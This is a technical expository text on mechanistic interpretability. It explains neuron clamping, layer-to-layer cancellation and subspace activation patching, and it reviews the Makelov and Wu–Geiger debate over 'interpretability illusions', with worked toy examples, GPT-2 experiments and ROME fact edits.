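Cancellation also occurs without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers wrote on about 100,000 tokens, counting attention and the MLP together as one layer. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. GPT-2 and Phi did not show it either, so results on compensation in GPT-2 may not generalise to other models.

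To check that the next layer was responding to the previous one, the researchers rescaled the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input. The opposition grew almost linearly as they increased the contribution from zero to twice its normal size. They also approximated the next layer by a linear map and examined the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. Many had values near −1, so the next layer cancels one unit for every unit written. Another group had values near 0.5, where the next layer adds half a unit for every unit written.

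If a neuron writes along a direction with a value of −1, the next block almost entirely cancels the change from clamping it along that direction, and does the same to the matching residual addition. The two edits are still equal, but neither may have much effect on the logits. Some effect may survive because the next layer can still write in other directions in response. The linear approximation also applies only to small changes, and Patrawala and colleagues found that the cancellation weakens once the previous layer's contribution exceeds about twice its normal size. A strong steering vector may therefore still have an effect where a modest clamp would be cancelled.

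### When a clamp has no effect

If clamping a neuron does not change the output, the neuron's total effect on the chosen measure is about zero for that change in activation and those inputs. The matching residual addition will also have no effect, and running it provides no independent evidence.

The clamp may have changed very little because the neuron's activation was already close to c, so a researcher should try more than one value of c.

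Averages can also hide an effect, especially for zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Clamping it to 4 removes the distinction. Clamping it to 0 puts it below its normal value for false statements in both cases, so if later layers treat low values as evidence of falsehood, the model will do worse on true statements and better on false ones, and its average accuracy might not change. Ahmad and colleagues make the related point that zero ablation changes the signal by a different amount for each pair of statements.

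Whether an effect shows up also depends on the output measure. Clamping an entropy neuron can change the loss and every probability without changing the top token, so an accuracy test could miss the effect.

If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, later computation has offset the write. To find where, a researcher can compare the edited and unedited streams after each block, or freeze later components at their unedited values, one at a time. Freezing can combine values that never occur together in a normal run, so it is better for locating a response than for measuring the neuron's usual importance.

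If another component carries the same information as the neuron, clamping either one alone changes little. Ahmad and colleagues found that small changes to both main neurons at once could produce a larger downstream response than the sum of the two separate responses. Null results from single neurons therefore do not show that the group is unimportant.

To explain how the unedited model reached its answer, a researcher has to determine whether the neuron was idle or later layers compensated for its removal. This distinction doesn't matter for pruning, which requires knowing only the neuron's total effect on representative inputs.

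## How patching a direction can open an unused pathway

Researchers can patch any direction in the hidden layer, not just a single neuron, by copying its value from a source run into a base run. They often want to do this because a model may represent a piece of information as a pattern across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find such a direction by training it so that patching it produces a desired output. However, a patch can also produce that output by giving the hidden layer a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces.

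Let v be a direction of length 1, and let Δh = h_source − h_base. The patch replaces the base run's component along v with the source run's and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged:

h_patched = h_base + (v · Δh) v

The MLP's output therefore changes by

(v · Δh) W_out v

It helps to split v into a part v_ker in the kernel of W_out and a part v_row in the row space. Since W_out maps v_ker to zero, the change in the output is

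(v_ker · Δh + v_row · Δh) W_out v_row

Only the row-space part of v determines the direction of the write, but the coefficient that scales it also depends on how much the two runs differ within the kernel of W_out. W_out discards those differences in an ordinary run, but the patch converts them into a vector that can affect later layers.

Adding (v · Δh) W_out v directly to the residual stream gives the same result as the original patch, so repeating the experiment this way cannot show where the coefficient v · Δh came from.

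### Combining a disconnected and a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues describe how patching a combination of two directions can affect the model's output even when patching either one alone does not. A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activations' component along it never changes the output. Every direction in the kernel of W_out is disconnected. A direction is dormant if copying the component along it from one natural input to another almost never changes the output, although setting it to some other value would. In the simplest case, this component is the same on all natural inputs.

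Let d be a direction of length 1 in the kernel along which the two runs differ. Let m be a dormant direction of length 1, orthogonal to d, along which the two runs have the same value. Patching along d writes nothing because W_out d = 0. Patching along m writes nothing because m · Δh = 0. Now take the mixture v = (d + m)/√2:

- The coefficient is v · Δh = (d · Δh)/√2, which comes entirely from d.
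- The written direction is W_out v = (W_out m)/√2, which comes entirely from m.
- The MLP's output changes by their product, ½ (d · Δh) W_out m.

Suppose the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (−1, 0), where the coordinates are the values along d and m. The patch moves the base state by −1 along each axis, to (0, −1). This removes the base run's value along d and adds a value along m that neither run had.

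Patching d and m together would not open the unused pathway, because it would copy both values from the source run, producing (−1, 0), and leave the MLP's output unchanged. Patching the whole layer also leaves m at its usual value. But patching a larger subspace is not always safe. If the two runs barely differ along the directions added to v, the patch will have almost the same effect as before.

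### Why equal weights have the largest effect

Consider the general mixture v = d cos α + m sin α, which has length 1 for any angle α. Its coefficient is (d · Δh) cos α, and it writes (W_out m) sin α. The change in the output is therefore

cos α sin α (d · Δh) W_out m

More weight on d gives a larger coefficient but a weaker write, and more weight on m does the reverse. The product cos α sin α reaches its maximum of ½ at 45°, where both directions have weight 1/√2. At 15° or 75°, the effect is half as large.

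Makelov and colleagues prove this for the case where m has exactly the same value on every input. If the runs also differ along m, the best mixture contains more of m. For example, if Δh is 4 along d and 3 along m, the best weights are about 0.45 on d and 0.89 on m.

### Why an MLP may contain both directions

Suppose an early layer writes a feature along a direction r in the residual stream, a late layer reads it from there, and an MLP in between plays no part. Makelov and colleagues argue that this MLP probably contains both components of the mixture.

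The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with the feature. The nonlinearity distorts this information but usually doesn't destroy it, as the probes on GPT-2 small's hidden activations showed. The kernel of W_out makes up most of the hidden space, so it probably contains some of this variation, which can be used as d. Because W_out has full rank, the hidden direction W_out⁺ r writes along r. If the MLP does not normally write this feature, that direction is approximately dormant and can serve as m.

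Patching the mixture makes the MLP write along r, the direction the late layer reads. The output can then change as if the feature had changed, even though the MLP had no role in communicating the feature. This argument depends mainly on where the MLP is in the network and very little on what the MLP has learned.

### A three-unit example

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. The input x produces the hidden vector (x, 0, x), because the hidden weights are (1, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is

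0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would change if it were not, so it is dormant. Unit 3 passes the input to the output.

Take a base run with x = 1 and a source run with x′ = 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so Δh = (4, 0, 4). For the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the coefficient is v · Δh = 4/√2, and the patch adds

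(4/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

| Patched from the source run | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the same output as patching unit 3 but leaves unit 3 unchanged, which is why Makelov and colleagues call the direction illusory. Patching the direction produces the hidden vector (3, 2, 1), and patching unit 3 produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either vector, but each entry of (1, 0, 5) occurs on some input, whereas no input sets unit 2 to 2.

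The match with unit 3 depends on unit 2's output weight being 2. If that weight were some other value k, the network would still copy every input correctly, because unit 2 is always zero on ordinary inputs. But patching the direction would give 1 + 2k instead of 5, so the network's behavior on ordinary inputs doesn't determine the result of the patch.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that the direction has exactly the same effect as patching all three units. A comparison of effect sizes would therefore not reveal anything unusual about it. They also derive how large the effect of a single direction can be. If w is the vector of output weights, patching along v changes the output by (v · w)(v · Δh), and the largest change over all directions is

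½ (w · Δh + ‖w‖ ‖Δh‖)

The direction with the largest effect on the output lies halfway between w and Δh. In the toy network, patching it changes the output by about 8.3, from 1 to 9.3, more than twice the effect of patching everything. A search that rewards larger effects would select this direction over both unit 3 and the illusory direction.

The equal-weights result is a special case. If Δh is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), the input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole state therefore has no effect, but patching only along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes changes the output by ½.

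### The same problem with single neurons

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching a neuron is a subspace patch along that neuron's axis. The formula above therefore applies, and the axis usually has a large component in the kernel too. The axis lies entirely in the row space only if no combination of the other neurons can write w_i, which is almost never the case when 3,072 neurons write to 768 dimensions.

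The squared lengths of the kernel parts of all neuron axes add up to the dimension of the kernel. In GPT-2 small, the kernel has 2,304 dimensions and there are 3,072 neurons, so on average 75% of an axis's squared length lies in the kernel.

This matters when neurons cancel one another. The whole-layer patch writes

W_out Δh = Σ Δh_i w_i

and a single term can be much larger than the sum. In the earlier example with write vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), the hidden vectors (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4) both produce the output (7, −1). Take the first as the base run and the second as the source run, so that Δh = (−1, 2, 2). Patching one neuron at a time changes the output by:

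- (−2, 0) for neuron 1
- (2, 2) for neuron 2
- (0, −2) for neuron 3

These changes add up to zero, so patching the whole layer has no effect. Patching one neuron has an effect only because the other two stay at their base values. Δh lies entirely in the kernel here, so the coefficient of each single-neuron patch comes entirely from the kernel.

This also affects clamps. Both runs write (7, −1), so later layers receive the same values from each. But clamping neuron 1 to zero changes the output by (−6, 0) in the base run and (−4, 0) in the source run, because the clamp removes neuron 1's variation between the runs, which the other neurons normally cancel.

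Neuron 1 is used in this example, since it writes (6, 0) in one run and (4, 0) in the other. But the MLP doesn't pass on the difference between the two inputs, and an effect from patching neuron 1 alone would suggest that it does.

### The row-space test

To detect a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues propose removing v_ker, the kernel part of v, and patching along the remaining part, v_row. If the original patch relied on variation in the kernel, the new patch should have little or no effect. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. They also compare how much activations vary across inputs along each part. Little variation along v_row and a lot along v_ker would fit their account.

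The developers of DAS objected to this test in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied it to unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer. The row space of the output weights is the line through (0, 2, 1), so unit 3's axis splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

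where the first vector is in the kernel and the second in the row space. Using the row-space part in the patch formula gives a coefficient of 0.2 · 4 = 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 · (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), and the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this measure, 80% of unit 3's effect depends on the kernel, and the test would classify the network's obvious signal path as an illusion.

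The result of 1.8 depends on the length of the row-space part, however. The patch formula requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. This reduces the effect twice, once in the coefficient and once in the write. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as a patch of the subspace spanned by v_row, which means rescaling the vector to length 1 first. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, with a coefficient of 4/√5. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is

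2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5

Unit 3 therefore passes the rescaled test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code rescales the vectors and that this makes the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, however, rescaling removes the gap.

Neither paper extends both versions of the test to the illusory direction, but the arithmetic is the same. The row-space part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and patching along it gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it.

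| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version singles out the illusory direction. Without rescaling, unit 3 looks worse than the illusory direction, and with rescaling both pass. Comparing the spreads does not help either, because unit 3's kernel part (rescaled to length 1) varies twice as much between the two runs as its row-space part, while the ratio for the illusory direction is only about 1.2.

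The test fails here because the network has a single output number. Its row space has only one dimension, so the row-space part of every direction lies on the same line. After rescaling, the patch always gives the same result as patching the whole hidden layer. In GPT-2 small, the row space of an MLP has 768 dimensions, and two hidden directions can have very different row-space parts. The toy network therefore shows that the test isn't guaranteed to work in general, but not that it is uninformative in a language model.

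Wu and colleagues' objection is strongest against the idea that any reliance on the kernel is suspicious. Most of a typical neuron's axis lies in the kernel, so a large kernel component is normal. The test is more informative when the rescaled row-space patch has almost no effect, because the model's own variation along that direction is too small to produce the result.

### Changing the basis

Whether the illusory direction is really illusory also depends on which directions one treats as the network's basic units. Makelov and colleagues describe the toy network's hidden layer with three other orthogonal directions:

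- (1, 1, 0)/√2
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3

An input x has components x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0 along the three directions of this basis, and their output weights are √2, 0 and √3. The first direction, the supposedly illusory one, passes the input to the output. The second, (−1, 1, −2)/√6, is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and the third, (−1, 1, 1)/√3, is dormant because its component is 0 for every input. Unit 3 is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions, so it has exchanged roles with the supposedly illusory direction, even though the network has not changed.

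Wu and colleagues use another basis, which keeps unit 3 and replaces the first two units with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The output is then the sum of three contributions:

x − x + x

The first two contributions normally cancel. Patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the source run changes only the first contribution, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching (−1, 1, 0)/√2 changes only the second, which gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network contains two valid copies of the input, one in unit 3 and one in the rotated direction. Their theory, causal abstraction, compares a network with a simpler causal model by intervening on both. It allows several correct descriptions of the same network.

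Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged this alternative reading. A pathway that looks dormant in one basis looks like two cancelling pathways in another, and a patch along one of them disturbs the cancellation. They consider real cancellation less likely, partly because they doubt that strong features often cancel almost exactly. Partial cancellation does occur, for example between the neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues studied.

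More importantly, finding such a pair is no evidence that training produced two opposing mechanisms, because the algebra guarantees one for every disconnected direction d that varies between the runs and every dormant direction m. Patching along (d + m)/√2 writes ½ (d · Δh) W_out m, and patching along (d − m)/√2 writes the opposite, so the two writes cancel exactly.

### Variation in directions the model cannot read

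Wu and colleagues also object to treating variation in the kernel as a defect. A network's inputs produce a limited set of hidden activations, which in the toy network is the line of vectors (x, 0, x). There is no reason for this set to be orthogonal to the directions that later computation ignores, and training does not require it. A direction that faithfully represents a feature will therefore often have a component in the kernel. Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that these cases will be common in MLPs, but regard them as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

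This explains why the coefficient v · Δh can include variation in the kernel, but it does not show that the unpatched model uses that variation. In the example where three neurons' changes cancelled, the two runs had different hidden vectors but wrote the same vector to the stream, so no later layer at that position could use the difference. A patch that makes later layers respond to the difference shows what the model can do after an intervention, but not how it normally produces its answer.

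Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of this kind evidence of latent causal structure, which is compatible with calling the pathway dormant. They disagree with Makelov and colleagues about whether a successful patch also shows that the patched direction represents the feature. The two groups are not completely divided, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which keeps the word "illusion".

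### Why component boundaries matter

Makelov and colleagues respond to the change of basis by arguing that the parts of a transformer are not interchangeable coordinates. Attention heads and MLPs appear to do different kinds of work. Tasks that rearrange or copy text from the prompt rely mostly on attention heads, while researchers have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. A basis that mixes activations from several components could make almost any direction look like the main signal path, but the explanation would be more complicated and less useful.

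In the toy network, the effect of patching a whole component depends on which units the component includes. If it includes all three, patching it gives 5, the same result as patching the illusory direction. Suppose instead that units 1 and 2 form an MLP and unit 3 is the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. Patching the whole MLP then gives 1, so the MLP does not pass on the change in the input, but patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 inside the MLP still gives 5. This direction looks like the normal path only in the first rotated basis, which mixes the MLP's units with the residual stream.

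The second rotated basis mixes only units 1 and 2, so the boundary does not rule out the description x − x + x. Under that description, the MLP contains two copies of the input that cancel before they reach the output. The MLP as a whole contributes nothing to the response under either description, and the two differ only in whether its internal directions count as meaningful.

A real MLP also has a nonlinearity, which the toy network lacks. It acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron basis has a special role in how the layer computes its activations. But W_out then combines the activations linearly, so several neurons can still cancel one another. Choosing neurons as the units therefore rules out many arbitrary rotations, but it doesn't guarantee that a single-neuron patch reflects what the layer normally passes on.

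Makelov and colleagues concede that it is hard to define the true mechanistic explanation needed to judge whether an effect is an illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise treat "illusion" as a matter of interpretation, and suggest measuring how much of an effect also appears when the whole state is patched at the same site. In the toy network, either all of the effect appears or none of it does, depending on whether the site includes unit 3.

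## The GPT-2 experiments and the dispute over them

In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues reported two experiments in which patching one direction in an MLP's hidden layer changed a language model's answer, although patching the whole hidden layer did not. The first used GPT-2 small and sentences about two people, and the second used the larger GPT-2 XL and facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation of both experiments after repeating part of the first.

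### The name task

GPT-2 small usually continues a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already traced how the model does it. Counting layers from 0, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that shows whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

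The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, and the earlier study found that it made no significant contribution. If the argument about disconnected and dormant directions is right, an MLP in this position should contain an unused pathway.

To test this, Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names:

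- "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to"
- "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to"

The correct answer to both prompts is "Mary", but the position signal differs. It steers the name movers away from the second name in the first prompt and away from the first name in the second prompt. If a patch successfully copies only this signal from the second prompt into the first, the name movers should avoid "Mary" and the model should answer "John", an error it makes on neither prompt without the patch.

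### Training the directions and measuring their effect

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the hidden layer of MLP 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The training set had several hundred pairs of prompts, half with the same two names in both prompts and half with four different names. The training objective favored directions that raised the logit of the name that the source run's position signal pointed to, relative to the other name. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training.

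Let D be the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. In unpatched runs D averages about 3.3, which makes the correct name 27 times as likely as the repeated one. The main measure is the fraction of this lead that a patch removes:

1 − D_patched / D_unpatched

A value of 0% means that the patch had no effect, and 100% means that the two names are tied. Above 100%, the model gives the wrong name the higher probability. A negative value means that the patch widened the gap in favor of the right name. The researchers also counted how often a patch flipped the prediction to the wrong name.

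| What the patch copied | MLP 8: lead removed | MLP 8: flipped | Stream: lead removed | Stream: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction trained by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its kernel part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the whole hidden layer of MLP 8 made the model slightly more confident in the correct answer. Patching a single direction in the same layer removed almost half of the correct name's lead. On a prompt where D is 3.3, that would reduce D to about 1.8, making the correct name six times as likely as the other name instead of 27 times.

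Most of this effect depended on the kernel of W_out. The kernel part of the trained direction had a length of about 0.65 and the row-space part about 0.75, close to the equal lengths that give the strongest effect in theory. Patching along the row-space part alone removed only 13.5% of the lead. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the write, about five-sixths of the original patch's coefficient came from differences in the kernel.

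The MLP's output changed accordingly. Makelov and colleagues measured how far it pointed in the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Without the patch, this value differed only weakly between the two name orders, but the patch made the difference strong and reversed its sign. The row-space part was therefore not perfectly dormant, which fits the small effect that remained when they patched it alone.

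### Why the residual stream is a safer site

In the residual stream, removing the kernel part of the trained direction reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. But "kernel" and "row space" have different meanings there. Later layers can read every direction in the stream after layer 8, so it has no true kernel. Makelov and colleagues instead used as the row space the 192 of 768 dimensions that three name-mover heads use to compute where to attend, and treated everything orthogonal to them as the kernel. Other heads and MLPs can still read this "kernel". That is why patching the "kernel part" in the stream could remove 13.9% of the lead, whereas patching a true kernel part has no effect.

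The two row-space tests are therefore not directly comparable. The MLP test removes variation that cannot affect the output, while the stream test removes variation that three selected heads do not read. The stream test is still informative, because the trained direction had 91% of its length in the 192 dimensions, and a random direction would have about half.

A direction found without DAS gives further support. The researchers calculated which change to the stream most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, and averaged it over many prompts. This gradient direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors. Patching along the gradient direction removed 111.5% of the lead and flipped 45.1% of predictions. Only the heads already known to write the position signal wrote different amounts along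 the trained direction for the two name orders. MLP 8 did not, even though patching its hidden direction made it write almost exactly along the trained direction.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update to a token position passes through it. A feature that earlier layers wrote at the last token can reach later layers at that position only through the patched state. It can bypass an MLP, because the stream carries it past the layer unchanged. The stream at one position is not a bottleneck for the whole model, however, since later attention heads also read other positions.

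A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that a trained direction has the same effect as the model's own signal. The direction in the stream removed 17 points more of the lead than the whole state did, and flipped 20 points more of the predictions. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts sum to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have counteracted the direction's effect.

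### Controls with random weights and larger subspaces

One possible explanation for the MLP result is that the earlier circuit study missed a real role for MLP 8. To test whether the effect depends on anything the layer has learned, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights whose outputs had the same typical length as MLP 8's. They trained a DAS direction in its hidden layer, calculated how patching that direction changed the random MLP's output, and added that change to the output of the real MLP 8, so that the rest of the model kept working normally.

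The patch in the random MLP reduced the correct name's lead even more than the patch in the trained one. A random MLP cannot have learned to process name order, but it still contains the disconnected and dormant directions that the mixture needs. Because the same procedure succeeds without any learned mechanism, a successful patch is no evidence that the real MLP 8 plays a part in the task, though the control does not rule that out. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this control in their reply.

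Another possibility is that the MLP represents name order in many dimensions and that a single direction captures too little of it. With 100-dimensional subspaces, the patch in MLP 8 removed 62% of the lead and flipped 13% of predictions. The researchers then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its kernel and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional space that all the parts span. This patch copied more of the source run but removed only 17% of the lead and flipped 2% of predictions. The theory predicts a smaller effect for a patch that sets the kernel and row-space values separately. In the residual stream, the same step changed the share of the lead removed only slightly, from 190% to 200%.

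They also checked whether a small training set makes the problem worse. Directions trained with only two names and one template worked considerably better on their training prompts than on new ones. These directions also had a small effect in layers far from the position signal. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

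### Does a 4% flip rate count as a finding?

Wu and colleagues repeated the search with the same model and data scripts, training each direction on 200 pairs and testing it on an unseen template. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the answer predicted by a simple causal model of the task. After layer 8, accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. It was 11% in the stream entering layer 8 and 48% in that layer's attention output, which fits the earlier finding that attention heads write the position signal.

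The two groups interpret the 4% differently. Wu and colleagues take it to mean that DAS found no relevant structure, since GPT-2 small solves 91.6% of the prompts and DAS had reached about 85% in their work on another model, Alpaca. On this view, the DAS result for MLP 8 was correct, because a researcher who judged directions by accuracy would have rejected the direction found there.

They also object that the logit measure can move without a change in behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the other name 0.495. A patch that lowers the first figure to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead in logits, but the answer stays the same and the probabilities hardly move. The arithmetic is right, but the example is far from typical for GPT-2 small. Halving a typical lead of 3.3 lowers the correct name's probability from about 96% to 84%, counting only the two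 names. The objection applies more strongly to the average, because a prompt with a tiny initial lead can produce a very large percentage.

Makelov and colleagues had explained that they preferred the logit measure because several components usually carry the same signal. Four heads write the name position, for example, and three heads do most of the reading, so changing one component that matters may not flip the answer. They argue that a component that reliably removes half of the lead is therefore significant, and that three such components together would change the prediction.

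The replication's results support this argument. Wu and colleagues trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately and got 0% accuracy for every one, including heads 6 and 10, which help to write the position signal. Accuracy stayed below 20% even for those two heads together. They reasonably concluded that the information is spread across heads, but this means that a component with low accuracy could have a partial role or none. Their own results therefore don't justify reading 4% as the absence of any relevant structure.

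The replication also compared the MLP's hidden activations with its output. Directions trained on the output flipped 0% of predictions in every layer. W_out has already removed any variation in its kernel, so a patch of the output cannot use that variation. The account of unused pathways therefore predicts a weaker effect for the output. The difference between 4% and 0% is too small to be a strong test, and the logit measure would have been more sensitive.

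Makelov and colleagues plotted the activations and showed that the kernel part of their MLP direction separated the two name orders much better than the row-space part did. They took this as a sign that the row-space part is dormant. Wu and colleagues also object that a correlation between an activation and a concept does not establish a causal role, since activations strongly correlated with a concept sometimes have little effect on predictions. This is a fair objection to the plots, but the causal evidence comes from patching the row-space part and from patching the whole layer, and neither result depends on the plots.

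### Facts in GPT-2 XL

In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to change facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. They took 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing fact editing, with five pairs for each of eight relations. In a typical pair, the base prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source prompt is "The Colosseum is in". They patched one MLP's hidden layer at the last token of the landmark's name to try to change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

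They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts at each layer they tested. Patching it often changed the answer to the one from the source prompt. The effect disappeared when they kept only the row-space part of the direction, and patching the entire hidden layer barely changed the difference between the two answers' logits. The name task showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on the same pair overfits. DAS has many parameters, so it should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. The experiment also cannot distinguish a direction that represents a landmark's location from one that makes the model return the source prompt's answer. They suspect that many directions could make the model return that answer, and they expect that the trained ones would not work for other facts.

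The trained directions support the charge of overfitting. The conference version by Makelov and colleagues reports that the kernel part had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the difference between the two landmarks' hidden activations. Training had largely copied the difference between these two inputs and combined it with a direction that writes the desired answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what DAS would find if it were trained on hundreds of facts, but it does show that an effect on a single pair is weak evidence about the model. The objection does not apply to the name task, where the test prompts used names and a template not seen in training.

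### From fact edits to hidden directions

Training on a single fact is normal when the aim is to edit a model. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes one fact by changing the output matrix of one MLP:

W_out′ = W_out + a bᵀ

This is a rank-one edit, since the matrix a bᵀ can write in only one direction. Let k be the average hidden vector at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and let y be an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. ROME sets

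a = y − W_out k

and chooses b so that b · k = 1 and b · h varies as little as possible over ordinary text. The edited layer then outputs y when its hidden vector is k.

The edit adds (b · h) a to the MLP's output for any hidden vector h. Such an edit can match any patch along a hidden direction at the patched token. Makelov and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a change along one hidden direction can reproduce a ROME edit on all tokens.

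An ordinary patch could not do this, because a direction of length 1 limits the size of the write. They instead allowed a vector v of any length and changed the hidden vector from h to h − (v · h) v. The MLP's output then changes by

−(v · h) W_out v

To write along a, the vector must have the form

v = α W_out⁺ a + u

where α is a number and u lies in the kernel of W_out. The term with the pseudoinverse produces the write, and u adds nothing to it. That leaves u free to adjust the coefficient, and the researchers chose it so that −α(v · h) matches b · h as closely as possible on typical activations. The result is again a mixture of a disconnected part that responds to the input and another part that writes the answer.

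In layers 20 to 35 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, the hidden intervention closely matched ROME. The two responded to similar hidden vectors and disturbed the MLP's output on other text to a similar degree. They also raised the probability of the false answer by similar amounts, as measured by the rewrite score, which is 0 if that probability does not change and 1 if it rises to 100%. When the researchers removed u from the hidden intervention, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

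These low scores reflect how the edit works and do not show that the layer stored nothing about the fact beforehand. ROME chooses b from the statistics of the hidden activations, without considering which directions affect W_out's output, and most of the hidden space lies in the kernel of W_out. Even an edit in a layer that stores the fact would therefore probably rely on the kernel to detect the subject.

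### What a successful edit says about where a fact is stored

A ROME edit works only if the MLP's hidden activations distinguish the subject from other subjects and its output matrix can write a vector that leads to the new answer. Many MLPs meet both conditions because the residual stream carries information about the subject through many layers. The edit can therefore add a new association to a layer that did not help recall the old one.

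This would explain a puzzling result. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that edits can succeed in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. The paper also points out that a successful edit in a layer suggested by localization does not show that other layers would have worked less well. Makelov and colleagues do not fault an edit for using a dormant pathway, since editing is meant to change the model. In their view, the illusion is inferring that the edited layer held the fact.

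Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location, and showed that edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They concluded that successful local edits provide "little to no evidence" that the edited locations encode the behaviour.

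Later work also indicates that the original fact often survives. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), edits by ROME and a related method, MEMIT, add an amplified signal that draws the attention of later layers and suppresses retrieval of the original fact. A single mask that removes these attention signals works across edits with different content, which would be surprising if each edit had replaced the stored fact. An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fits this account. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, "Germany" became the model's top prediction by layer 24, about 15 layers earlier than the original answer had. The model processed the new fact differently from the old one in this case, but one example cannot establish a general pattern.

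A successful edit shows that changing this layer is enough to change the answer. To find out whether the layer supplied the original answer, a researcher has to intervene on what the unedited layer writes, for example by replacing its whole output with its output on another prompt. Even if intervening on one layer has no effect, several layers may supply the fact together.

### Disagreements about data and about explanation

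The two groups hardly disagree about what happened in the name task. Their flip rates match, and both find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8. Both also conclude that the model does not carry the signal in that layer's MLP, Wu and colleagues because DAS failed to flip predictions, and Makelov and colleagues because the whole-layer patch failed.

The dispute over single fact pairs is about data, and further experiments could resolve it. Researchers could train a direction on many facts of the same relation, test it on new ones, and then remove its kernel part. If the direction generalised and still lost its effect without the kernel part, overfitting could not be the whole explanation. If it did not generalise, the original result would mainly show the risk of training on too few examples.

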